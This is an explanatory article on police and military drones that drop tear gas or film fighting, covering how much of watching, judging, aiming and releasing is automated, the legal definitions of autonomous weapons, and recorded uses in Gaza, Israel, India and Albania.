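# Drones for riot control and combat filming, and human control over the use of force

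## Drones, tear gas and degrees of human control

Police forces and armies fly small drones to watch crowds, drop tear gas on them and film fighting. Software can do part of this work, and governments, armies and campaigners disagree about how much it should do, especially when the work includes using force on people.

On 15 August 2026, police in Chandigarh, in northern India, used three drones at a protest march, the Hindustan Times reported in *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells*. One watched the march, another made announcements to the marchers, and the third dropped tear gas after a few marchers had reached the barricades with swords. Such an operation involves watching the crowd, judging what people in it are doing, deciding whether to use force, releasing the gas and recording what happened. A person, a machine or both together can carry out each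 step.

### The aircraft and its load

Small police drones are usually multicopters, which have four or more rotors. A flight computer adjusts the rotors' speeds many times a second so that the aircraft hovers when the pilot lets go of the controls. Even the simplest model is therefore partly automated, since the pilot chooses where it goes and the computer keeps it level. A camera under the body films the ground, and a data link, normally a radio signal, carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Armies in Ukraine also widely use small first-person-view drones to film and to strike. The pilot steers these through the drone's own live camera.

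The weak point of a remotely controlled drone is its data link, which distance, buildings and deliberate jamming can all break. A drone that loses the link must land, fly home or carry on without its operator. Some of the military interest in autonomy comes from wanting drones to finish an attack after losing the link.

Senior officers told the Hindustan Times that the Chandigarh gas drone could carry a payload of 7 to 8 kilograms, while a tear gas grenade weighs about 200 grams. Someone pulls the grenade's pin before loading it, and a clamp on the drone then holds it as a thrower's hand would. The grenade bursts about four seconds after the clamp opens. If dropped from 20 metres, it reaches the ground in about two seconds. The operator stands away from the crowd but with a clear view of it. The city's inspector general of police said that his officers could turn the drone back if they thought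 civilians might come to harm, but once the clamp opens they cannot recall the grenade.

He also said that a drone places gas more accurately than a person throwing it and spares officers the gas that the wind blows back at them. Both claims are plausible, but they come from a force defending its new equipment, and he gave no measurements to support them.

### What tear gas does

Tear gas is generally a cloud of fine solid particles or droplets rather than a gas. CS, the compound police use most, is a solid that a grenade scatters into the air. It irritates the eyes, nose, mouth and lungs, apparently by activating a receptor on pain-sensing nerve endings. People weep, cough, struggle to breathe and temporarily cannot see. Symptoms usually begin after 20 to 60 seconds of exposure and pass within half an hour of leaving the cloud. Chemicals whose irritant effects normally fade soon after exposure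 ends are called riot control agents.

CS is classed as a less-lethal weapon, meant to subdue people without killing them, but it can still injure or kill. People with asthma are at particular risk, as is anyone who breathes a high concentration or cannot get out of an enclosed space. The canister itself can fracture a skull or destroy an eye if it hits someone directly, and manufacturers warn police not to fire cartridges straight at people. A drone that drops a grenade from above a crowd avoids the flat, fast shot from a launcher, but the grenade still lands where people are standing. There is little published research on lasting harm, and most of it is weak.

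Tear gas also spreads. An officer can hit one person with a baton, but when an officer aims gas at one person, everyone in the target area or downwind of it breathes the gas. Better aim makes that area smaller but does not confine the gas to one person.

### Who decides: one stone-thrower, four arrangements

Suppose a few thousand people are marching peacefully. One man throws a stone at the police line and steps back into the crowd. A drone carrying a gas grenade hovers overhead.

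A person controls both the flight and the payload of a remotely piloted drone from a distance. The pilot, or an officer beside the pilot, sees a man throw something, judges whether it was a stone or a water bottle, notices the family standing next to him, and decides whether to release the payload. The aircraft provides a view and a steady hover. As Anews, a Turkish news channel, points out in an explainer on "killer robots", such a drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator, so a military drone need not be an autonomous weapon.

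Software can also scan the video for violence, draw a box around the man and propose a tear gas drop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that particular use. The person still decides, but the software has framed the choice, and they have to look outside the box for people it leaves out. They may not be able to do that in two seconds on a small screen. The disputed standard of "meaningful human control" addresses this problem by requiring a person to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force, so pressing a button is not enough to meet it.

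With a human on the loop, the drone moves over the man and releases the gas unless a supervisor stops it in time. A supervisor's inaction has the same result whether they agree, hesitate or are busy with another drone.

Without the supervisor, the human decision comes earlier, in the morning, when an officer sets the drone to gas anyone who throws an object in a certain square before dusk. At two o'clock the software matches the movement of the man's arm to a stored pattern, and the clamp opens. The officer chose a kind of behaviour, a place and a span of hours, but nobody chose this man as the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflict, describes this problem in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026): users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where".

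A weapon of this sort is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines the term in nearly the same words. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023), which covers the revision of the department's Directive 3000.09, quotes a definition that expressly includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. A weapon with a human on the loop, who can stop it, is therefore still an autonomous weapon system.

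The Pentagon uses a separate term, "semi-autonomous", for weapons that engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches this category roughly to the human in the loop. The match is imprecise because an operator can select a group. If an operator selects a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The problem is worse with a crowd, because people constantly join it, leave it and move around within it.

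Neither definition requires force to be lethal. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to both lethal and non-lethal force but excludes unarmed platforms. It would cover an American military drone that selected people to tear-gas, but not a camera drone, however independently it flies. The directive does not bind police forces.

States have been working in Geneva towards a common definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS provisionally settled on this description: a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Two provisions in the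 draft are relevant to the stone-thrower. A weapon stays in the category even if a person set the target's parameters, as the officer did in the morning, and even if the user employs it only to injure people or damage objects.

### The same machine under different orders

Hardware alone rarely shows which arrangement applies. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that it can fly a whole mission by itself while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 attack drone, says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces in Libya without a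 data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded from this that the drone had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. Settling such a case would require the orders, the software settings and a log of the operator's actions, and outsiders seldom have any of these.

Governments have not agreed on how much control is enough either. American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September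 2026 that human control was important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria warned that this would lead to many different national interpretations, and asked for negotiations on a protocol. Almost every government in these talks endorses human control in some form, so an endorsement alone doesn't show how much control a government would require.

### Riot, assembly and armed conflict

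The rules on using force against someone throwing stones depend on how the rest of the crowd is behaving. In a riot, violence is widespread and serious. If one person or twenty throw stones while thousands walk peacefully, the event is still a peaceful assembly with some violent participants. Police may act against the throwers, but the others keep their right to be there, and tear gas affects both groups.

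Accounts of the Chandigarh protest differ on whether it was peaceful and on the order of events. Police sources told The Tribune, for *Simranjit Mann arrested; son among 21 booked*, that the protesters had tried to break through the barricades with swords, axes and spears. The Daily Jagran's *Tear Gas, Water Cannons, Stone-Pelting* (2026) cites one of the protest's leaders, who called it a peaceful march with black flags. It also reports that police used water cannon and gas in response to stone-throwing, while a Hindi video report by ETV Bharat (2026) says the stone-throwing came after the gas from the drone. A program that labelled the scene from above would have to decide within seconds a question on which people who followed the day closely still disagree.

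International humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, which is fighting between states or organised armed groups. It allows a soldier to attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, provided that the soldier does not target civilians, avoids disproportionate harm to them and takes precautions. In policing, where there are no enemy combatants, human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort. An officer therefore has to justify force by what a particular person is doing at that moment.

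On that ground, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concludes that autonomous weapons aimed at people would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law if police used them. The ICRC wants such weapons banned, and no court ruling cited in the paper supports its legal judgement. Its reasoning is still hard to refute, because a setting made hours earlier cannot establish that force against a particular person was the last resort.

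Treaties prohibit tear gas as a weapon of war, but most countries allow it for domestic policing.

The Geneva talks, the most detailed international work on machines and the use of force, concern war and mostly do not cover police drones over demonstrations. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on late changes that narrowed the report's scope from all international law to only humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Anews reported that the review conference that followed gave the experts two more years and left open whether any new rules will be binding.

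### How police came to fly drones

Police in several countries adopted drones from the mid-2000s, mainly because they cost less than helicopters. Merseyside Police in England was testing one in 2007. It caught a car thief with one in 2010, but had to stop flying a week later because it had no licence. In the United States, a dozen forces had applied for permits by March 2013. The mayor of Seattle ordered his police to give up their plans in February 2013 after residents objected, but departments elsewhere continued to buy drones. In 2016, 167 American police and fire departments bought them, twice as many as the year before.

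Nearly all of these aircraft carried cameras and no weapons, though US Customs and Border Protection was already considering "non-lethal weapons designed to immobilize" people. Police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers in February 2024. A senior Chandigarh officer told the Hindustan Times that her force had taken the idea from Haryana.

Few people object to a machine that keeps a camera steady or stores the video. The dispute is about which of the steps in between a person must take: judging that a man is violent, deciding that gas is warranted, and opening the clamp to release it.

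## What is automated in the drones now in use

Software now does most of the flying and much of the camera work on police drones. It can launch the aircraft, choose a route, steer around walls and keep one person in the frame. On the police models described here, an operator still picks the person to follow and interprets what that person is doing. Most of the public information comes from manufacturers, who know their products well but also want to sell them. There is less independent evidence, mainly accident reports, a government safety notice and academic experiments.

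The Skydio X10, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) flies, is a good example of how far automation has gone. The quadcopter weighs at most 2.5 kilograms at take-off and can fly for 40 minutes. Its Californian maker began with a consumer camera drone, the R1. According to MIT News, some people called the R1 the "selfie drone" because it tracked and filmed its subject while avoiding obstacles on its own.

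### Take-off and navigation

Police departments keep the X10 in docks, weatherproof boxes from which it can take off with nobody nearby. Skydio's data sheet *Dock for X10D* (2025) gives a launch time of 20 seconds, while its product page on sending drones to emergency calls, *The command center for Drone as First Responder*, gives less than 16 seconds.

Skydio's documents differ on whether a person has to approve the launch. On the product page, the software fills in the location from the emergency call and the operator confirms. In the brochure *DFR Command*, the operator launches the drone with one click after an alert from a dispatch system, a number-plate reader or an acoustic sensor. But according to *FAQs about X10*, a call or a gunshot detector can also launch the drone automatically. Whether a person approves the launch therefore seems to depend on how each police department sets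 up its system. Skydio names no department that has removed the operator's approval. Remote flights beyond the pilot's sight still need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Once the drone is in the air, software plots a route around terrain, buildings and restricted airspace, and Skydio's drones automatically keep clear of one another. The onboard computer builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings from camera images and steers around obstacles. The U.S. Air Force described an X10D (the government version of the X10) that it photographed in 2024 as navigating and scanning without manual control. The basic ability is older than the X10. *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes the agency's tests of quadcopters that navigated mock urban areas without human help.

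It is harder to establish how reliably all this works over a city. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, the LAPD reported two crashes in a first year of more than 3,500 flights. In November 2025, a drone helping with crowd control during a World Series baseball game lost its connection and crashed onto a pavement. The police blamed the number of mobile phones in the area. Four days later, another drone hit a high-rise at night, and the department did not separate the possible roles of the software, the pilot and the conditions in its report.

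A drone that loses its link is supposed to fly home by itself. In the safety bulletin *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Interior tells its crews not to use radios within 12 inches (30 centimetres) of an X10 controller, because interference can cut the link and trigger this automatic return. This restriction is awkward for police officers, who carry radios on their bodies. DroneXL does not explain why the drone at the baseball game came down instead of returning, but notes that radio congestion is likely to be worst during crowd control.

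### Following a person

To track a person or vehicle with the X10, the operator moves the cursor over the video until a box appears around the subject, then clicks. Skydio calls this function Shadow and offers it in two modes. In Track mode, the software only turns the camera to keep the subject in view while the pilot flies. In Follow mode, the software also moves the aircraft, keeping roughly the same height and viewing distance as when the operator switched the mode on. Follow works only above 60 feet (18 metres) and with obstacle avoidance running. The operator remains responsible for safe flight throughout.

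If the subject disappears behind a building, the software predicts their movement and tries for about five seconds to find them again. Skydio acknowledges that during this time the software may start following someone who looks similar. The company also advises pilots to film at an angle, because the software has more trouble recognising people from directly above.

These limits matter a good deal over a demonstration, because people in a crowd constantly block one another from view, many dress alike, and a drone has to be roughly overhead to drop something. Skydio's guide gives no figure for how often the lock jumps. In release notes for the X10D, Skydio labels Shadow a beta, or test version.

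### How a drone films without a pilot

Skydio's guide explains how to use Shadow but not how the software calculates a flight path. *Autonomous Aerial Cinematography In Unstructured Environments With Learned Artistic Decision-Making* (Bonatti, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematics of one method, which a university project used to build a drone that films a moving person, car or bicycle without a pilot.

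The software first finds the subject in the camera image and estimates where they are and which way they are facing. It then forecasts their path over the next ten seconds. Because a person on foot can turn at any moment, the researchers used a crude forecast in which the person keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. Meanwhile, a laser scanner measures about 300,000 points a second, from which the computer builds a map of one-metre cubes. It treats any cube not yet scanned as a possible obstacle.

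The planner looks for the flight path with the lowest total penalty:

J(ξ) = J_smooth + λ₁ · J_obs + λ₂ · J_occ + λ₃ · J_shot

Here ξ is the drone's path and J is its total penalty. J_smooth grows with jerky motion, which blurs the picture. J_obs grows as the drone nears obstacles, and J_occ grows when something blocks the camera's view of the subject. J_shot grows as the drone moves away from the distance and angle the user asked for. J_smooth has a fixed weight of one, and the three λs (lambdas) set how much each of the other penalties counts relative to it.

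The obstacle term penalises paths that pass too close to obstacles. Let d be the distance from a point on the path to the nearest obstacle, and ε the safety margin. The penalty is zero beyond the margin and (d − ε)² / 2ε within it. With a margin of 4 metres, the penalty is 0 at 4 metres from a tree, 0.5 at 2 metres, and 2 at the tree itself. The planner adds up these penalties along the whole path. It also adds them up along the line of sight from the camera to the subject, to penalise a blocked view.

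Suppose a runner is about to pass behind a tree, and the drone can either squeeze past the trunk or swing wide. In this invented example, squeezing past has penalties of 2 for jerkiness, 3 for nearness to the tree, 0 for a blocked view and 1 for poor framing. The penalties for swinging wide are 1, 0, 2 and 4. If all the weights are one, the totals are 6 and 7, so the drone squeezes past. If the user doubles λ₁, the weight on obstacles, the totals become 9 and 7, so the drone swings wide and gets a worse picture. A higher λ₂ would favour paths that keep the runner in sight, even if the flight were rougher. A higher λ₃ would keep the drone closer to the angle the user wanted.

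The formula does not rule out any path. It adds a large penalty for flying close to a tree, but the computer can still choose that path if it reduces other penalties enough. People decide how much each penalty counts when they set the weights before take-off, and the computer applies those weights in flight.

Because the computer doesn't have time to compare every possible path, it starts from its previous plan and shifts it step by step to reduce the penalty, stopping when further changes bring little improvement. It repeats this about five times a second. The resulting path may not be the best available, but the researchers say it is almost always acceptable.

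A second program chose whether to film the subject from the front, back, left or right. It learned by trial and error, using scores from either a formula or people who rated clips from one to five. In one field test it filmed from the left on open ground, moved behind the subject when a line of trees appeared, and returned to the left at a gap in the trees.

The researchers flew the drone for more than two hours in total near Pittsburgh, covering almost six kilometres among trees, slopes and mounds of earth, without hitting anything. Finding the subject in the picture was harder. A detector trained on a standard set of photographs found fewer than a third of the people and cars in the aerial footage, because they were distant, blurred or at unusual angles, and the researchers had to retrain it with their own pictures. They also ran these tests themselves, with one subject at a time. They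 say that extending their framing formula to several subjects is trivial, which may be true for filming a group, but keeping track of one person in a moving crowd is a different problem.

Later projects built on this work. *Do You See What I See?* (2020) covers the coordination of several filming drones. *Batteries, camera, action! Learning a semantic control space for expressive robot cinematography* (2020) describes controls that let a user ask for an expressive effect instead of setting angles and distances. *Imitation Learning in the Wild* explains how Skydio's researchers instead trained a drone to copy an existing autopilot. At first they scored the drone on how closely its actions matched the autopilot's, but it coped badly with tree branches. They then switched to the autopilot's own reward function, which scores how well the drone flies, much like the penalties in Bonatti and colleagues'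 formula. With three hours of training data, the drone could follow a target through light woodland.

None of these systems has to identify what the subject is doing, so they would use the same calculations to follow a cyclist or a man holding a stone.

### Zooming in, reading plates and raising alerts

According to Skydio's FAQ, an operator using the X10's zoom camera can detect a person at 8,200 feet (2.5 kilometres) and read a number plate at about 800 feet (240 metres). The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) also reports the company's claim that the sensors can identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet (760 metres). In camera specifications, detecting a person usually means seeing that someone is there, which takes far less detail than identifying them. Skydio's detection figure describes what an operator can make out on the screen, so it doesn't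 show that software could recognise anyone at that range. The company gives no test conditions.

Promotional figures for this drone deserve some caution. The LAPD has said its drones cover "two miles in two minutes", which DroneXL calculated as close to 60 miles an hour, but Skydio gives the X10's top speed as 45.

In Skydio's example of a search for a stolen car, the officer reads the number plate through the zoom camera and decides whether it is the right vehicle. Flock Safety, a competitor, has automated this step. The company says in *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) that when an operator zooms in on a plate, its software checks the number against police lists and immediately reports a match. The company also offers a one-click function that makes the drone follow a vehicle and predict its path when buildings or trees hide it.

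The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that wants tighter limits on police drones, quotes a Flock executive telling potential customers that the company's drones are "flying LPR [licence-plate reader] cameras". EFF adds that not every Flock drone runs the feature. It says that plate readers in general routinely make mistakes, and that police have stopped the wrong drivers as a result. It gives no error rate for drones, whose distance and motion might well make mistakes more common.

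The operator gets a plate alert when a license plate number is on a list. Other alerts concern emergency calls, gunshot sensors or nearby aircraft. Neither Skydio's product page nor Flock's announcement lists an alarm for violence in a crowd, although researchers have built and tested software for that purpose.

Because the flying is automated, one operator can run several drones. Skydio's video *Two operators fly 8 drones at once* records a live demonstration in which two former police officers respond to a suspicious person, a stolen car and a burglary, eventually with eight drones in the air. This sales demonstration shows that the software can manage eight aircraft, but not how two tired officers would cope with real calls. The Intercept describes the operators as "tracking license plates and automatically following people of interest". DroneXL (2026) applies "automatically" to the tracking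 of plates instead, which makes the system sound more automated than it does in Skydio's own stolen-car example.

According to Flock, one pilot can manage several aircraft by switching between them while the others hover or fly automated routes. In March 2026 the FAA approved flights of up to four Skydio drones per pilot, and DroneXL counted 12 public safety agencies with that permission. Researchers have run experiments on whether one person can also keep track of events in four videos. The LAPD told The Intercept that both its pilots and staff on the ground watch the live video.

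### Telling hostile people from harmless ones

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has also tried to automate part of the judgement about people. Its programme page, *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* (URSA), describes autonomous systems meant to help American troops "discriminate the subtle differences between hostile and innocent people" before coming into contact with them. *Tough Dilemma of Urban Warfare*, from the Israeli security news site iHLS, illustrates the problem with a van speeding towards a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have 15 seconds, or about 370 metres, to work out whether it is full of explosives or children.

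Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes a planned system that would measure people's reactions to natural or deliberately created stimuli to help infer their intent. A spoken warning could serve as such a stimulus. The method's weakness is that people can react in the same way for different reasons. A man who keeps walking after a warning may be hostile, but he may also be deaf or not speak the language.

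DARPA evidently saw separating threats from noncombatants as the unsolved part. It asked for new algorithms to do this, not for new sensors or aircraft, according to iHLS's *Autonomous Technologies that Indicate Hostile Intent Required*. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, told Defense One that he had brought in ethics advisers from the start, which he described as a new approach (*Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019).

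DARPA says that humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a threat. They would be in the loop, but they would already have seen whom the software had flagged as suspicious. The agency's programme page gives no error rates. URSA therefore shows what DARPA wanted such software to do, but it is not evidence that a drone can reliably judge anyone's intentions.

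### Aiming

The clearest case of software that helps to aim crowd-control weapons is a gun turret, not a drone. In 2022 the Israeli army installed one over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Its maker, the Israeli company Smart Shooter, designed it to fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. According to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of an article in the newspaper Haaretz, the army said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets in the pilot stage. Sponge-tipped bullets have caused serious injuries in the West Bank and Israel. Vice quotes an army spokesman as saying that the trial of remotely controlled crowd dispersal did "not include remote control of live gunfire".

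The army also mounted two robotic guns on a tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. In Ynetnews' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, residents say the guns repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. In *Israel Deploys Remote-Controlled Robotic Guns in West Bank*, Mcneil (2022) reports residents' claims that the guns fire without warning. One student said the gun was faster than the soldiers.

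*Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022) says the software tracks targets to make the shots more accurate. VocabFire's *Israel Uses Robotic Weapons in West Bank* (2022), a copy of a Voice of America report, says people operate the guns by remote control, with no soldiers beside them. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the system, also calls the guns remote-controlled. However, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's database entry, *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), says the Hebron gun "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The news reports are better evidence than that summary, particularly because the army and its critics agree that the guns are remote-controlled.

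Remote control can still leave part of the decision to software. In one design, the operator might mark a man, let the software keep the weapon aimed at him as he runs, and decide when to fire. In another, the operator might mark him and let the software choose when to fire. The spokesman's statement covers the ammunition and the use of remote control, but not how the operator and software divide the work on each shot.

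Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, told Mcneil that drones' better aim and lack of emotion could reduce violence. That is at least possible with sponge-tipped bullets, but less so with gas, because gas spreads.

### The last stage of a drone strike

In the war in Ukraine, software guides some first-person-view drones during the last part of an attack, when the drone is flying low, may be close to jammers and is most likely to lose its link to the pilot. The pilot marks a target in the video while the link still works, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it. Both Ukrainian and Russian forces have used these drones.

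As of 2026, the guidance still has weaknesses similar to those of a police drone's tracking software. Smoke, trees, poor light or a sudden turn can break the lock, and the lock can shift to a similar object nearby. When a police drone's camera switches to the wrong pedestrian, the operator loses some footage, but an armed drone that switches targets this way may kill someone. If the link is lost, the pilot also cannot call off the attack when a civilian walks into view or a soldier surrenders.

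Because the pilot selects the target, such a drone fits the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category. Developers also claim to have drones that find their own targets, but outsiders can seldom check how these work in combat. Anews observes that armies are making their systems more autonomous, while public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

### Release

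The X10 can carry a dropper, which Skydio offers for delivering radios, medical kits and other equipment. Reports of drones that drop tear gas either describe an operator who releases it, as in Chandigarh, or do not specify how it is released. Opening a clamp is technically simpler than following one person through a crowd, so if a person still releases the gas, it is probably because police forces and manufacturers want it that way.

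| Function | Degree of automation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off from a dock | Automatic after an operator's click; Skydio also offers launch without one | Good for one-click launch, with thousands of LAPD flights; manufacturer's claim only for launch without a click |
| Navigation and obstacle avoidance | Largely automatic, with a pilot able to take over | Good: military tests and daily police use, but also two crashes in Los Angeles |
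| Following a person or vehicle | Automatic once an operator selects the subject | Moderate: detailed manufacturer's guide with stated limits, no independent error rate |
| Filming | Automatic path and choice of shot in research drones | Good for one subject at a time, from the developers' own field tests; little for crowds |
| Reading number plates | Automatic on some Flock drones; by eye in Skydio's example | Moderate: manufacturer's documents and a critic's account, no error rate for drones |
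| Alerting | Automatic for listed plates, sensors and nearby aircraft | Mostly manufacturers' claims |
| Judging hostile intent | Research goal, with the final decision left to people | Weak: programme aims without published error rates |
| Aiming crowd-control weapons | Software tracks the target and a person operates the gun remotely | Moderate for remote control; weak on how each shot works |
| Last-stage guidance in Ukraine | Automatic after a pilot marks the target | Moderate for its use in general; weak for individual strikes |
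| Releasing tear gas | By an operator, where reports describe it | Moderate: police and press accounts, some of which leave the point open |

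## Recorded uses of tear gas drones against protesters

Since 2018, soldiers and police have dropped tear gas from drones on protesters in Gaza, Israel, India and Albania. Most public information about this comes from journalists, human rights groups, video, and police officers defending their equipment. These accounts don't include flight logs, maps of where the canisters landed, or a separate count of the people they hurt.

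### Products before protests

Companies were selling drones for this purpose several years earlier. The South African firm Desert Wolf launched the Skunk, an eight-rotor aircraft with four paintball barrels, at a security fair in Johannesburg in May 2014. It could fire dye, solid plastic balls or pepper balls. The Blaze quotes the company's promise of "80 pepper bullets per second stopping any crowd in its tracks". At that rate the drone would empty its 4,000-ball hopper in 50 seconds, too fast for an operator to choose a person for each ball.

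The first customers were South African mine owners, according to The Blaze, at a time when a miners' strike had lasted 21 weeks and some protesters had died. In *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (2015), Crowley, an arms-control researcher at the University of Bradford, cites the company's managing director, who told the BBC that "an international mining house" had ordered 25 Skunks just after the fair. By October 2015 the director claimed orders for about 400 from seven customers. A spokesman for the International Trade Union Confederation called the drone a "deeply disturbing and repugnant development". The sales figures come from the seller, and Crowley's entry on the Skunk lists orders and deliveries but no use against a crowd.

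The South African government told Crowley's team that it could not control the Skunk's export. Desert Wolf sold the aircraft without barrels or pepper balls, so it was not supplying a chemical. The aircraft's specifications also fell below the thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries that covers missiles and larger drones.

Crowley found similar products elsewhere. A sheriff's office in Texas bought a small unmanned helicopter and in 2012 was considering arming it with tear gas and rubber bullets. Chinese companies promoted drones with tear gas launchers at police exhibitions in 2012 and 2014. In 2015 police in Lucknow, in northern India, acquired five drones that could release pepper spray. The police chief said after test flights that they could "precisely target the mob in winds and congested areas", but as of that December Crowley had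 found no report of their use. In November 2015 the Israeli company ISPRA displayed the Cyclone, a drone attachment with 12 small munitions, in Paris and promised "maximum accuracy" and "minimum injuries to civilians".

Crowley warned that police could use remotely operated devices to gas large peaceful gatherings, and that the gas could injure or kill bystanders. He also warned that armies could use the devices in war, and that armed groups or private security companies could buy them. He feared that the technology would help to develop weapons that choose their own targets. But he wrote that some of these devices could be useful to police under strict rules, and that hand-held sprays and grenades can be an important alternative to firearms. He asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, to decide which devices the treaty forbids.

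A NATO exercise partly supports his fear of misuse. German researchers had designed a small unmanned glider to deliver a kilogram of "non-lethal" payload, and NATO included the idea in table-top war games. The players, especially on the opposing team, used the imaginary glider often, loading it with riot control weapons but also with explosives, narcotics and money. The real project had ended by 2011.

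Several of Crowley's warnings have come true. Operators have used tear gas drones against peaceful protesters and a field hospital in Gaza, and Ukraine has accused Russian forces of dropping tear gas on its soldiers from drones. In the recorded protest cases, however, the operators were police or soldiers, not private guards or armed groups. None of the accounts describes a drone selecting its own targets.

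Simpler equipment already released tear gas automatically. The Intercept's article on Crowley's work mentions a German machine that releases it in response to a possible robbery. The machine's owner decides in advance that anyone who triggers it will be gassed, much as the officer in the stone-throwing example decided in the morning. The machine does not assess the person before releasing the gas.

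### Gaza and Israel

Tear gas drones first came into widespread use in 2018, during weekly protests at the border between Gaza and Israel. Israeli forces also fired live ammunition at these protests, killing about 200 Palestinians and injuring thousands. Lethal in Disguise, a project by doctors and civil-liberties groups that want tighter limits on crowd-control weapons, reports that the drones released gas on both violent and peaceful protesters, including children and older people. A foreign correspondent reported seeing a drone drop gas about 500 metres inside Gaza, above a communal tent holding women and children who were not taking part in the protest.

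Lethal in Disguise reports that the United Nations Commission of Inquiry into the protests found that a drone had dropped tear gas on a clearly marked field hospital. This is the most important finding about these drones because it comes from an official inquiry and concerns patients and medical staff, whom nobody had reason to disperse. Either the operator missed, and the drone was less accurate than manufacturers promise, or the operator hit the intended place, and the drone's accuracy did not protect the people inside.

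Police began to use tear gas drones within Israel in 2022. They had earlier adopted sponge-tipped bullets and "skunk water", a foul-smelling liquid unrelated to Desert Wolf's drone, which the army had also first used on Palestinians. In January 2022 thousands of people gathered in the Negev desert in the south to protest against the dispossession of Bedouin citizens. Police dispersed them with sponge bullets, stun grenades and gas from drones. They had not previously used the drones against Israeli citizens.

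In April and May, police also responded to riots in the compound of the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem by dropping tear gas by drone. Photographs show worshippers, including children and elderly people, running in all directions as several capsules fall from a drone. Officers who fire gas from a police line usually want people to move away from it, but gas that lands in the middle of a crowd gives people no common direction to move in. In a walled compound, people rushing for the gates could injure one another even if no capsule hit anyone.

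The Israeli forces buy their gas capsules from ISPRA, which makes the Cyclone, and the release system from another Israeli firm, SPECRYS. Lethal in Disguise calls the weapon "inherently inaccurate" and warns that capsules could hit people on the head or in the eyes. It cites incidents and photographs but no tests of where capsules land, which is not enough to show that the inaccuracy is inherent. ISPRA's advertised "maximum accuracy" also goes beyond the evidence.

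### Shambhu and Chandigarh

In February 2024, police in Haryana used tear gas drones at Shambhu, on the state's border with Punjab, to stop farmers marching towards Delhi. The Hindustan Times mentions this in passing as the first such use in India. It does not give the number of canisters or injuries, or any account from the farmers.

According to the Hindustan Times, supporters of the Qaumi Insaaf Morcha, a protest movement, marched in Chandigarh toward the governor's residence on 15 August 2026 and met three layers of barricades. Some tied barricades to tractors and pulled them away. Police used 100 tear gas shells and threw most of them by hand, so the drone dropped fewer than half. Stones injured at least eight police officers. The newspaper gives no figure for injured protesters.

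The city's inspector general of police said that his force would use these drones only "in exceptional cases where there is a risk of injury to personnel". This is a weak limit because the movement's earlier protests in the city had largely ended in violence and injured several officers, so the police could expect such a risk whenever the movement marched. The condition also does not cover the danger to people standing near the target.

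### Tirana

In Tirana, the Albanian capital, police used gas drones during a much longer conflict. Protests began in late May 2026 against a luxury resort linked to Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, and grew into a campaign for the resignation of Prime Minister Edi Rama. On 30 October the interior minister counted 347 injured in two weeks, according to Albanian Daily News' *347 Injured in Two Weeks of Violent Protests in Tirana* (2026): 200 police officers, 107 protesters and 39 bystanders, including journalists. These figures add up to 346, but the head of the state police counted 201 officers, which would account for the difference. Seven officers were suspended and under investigation.

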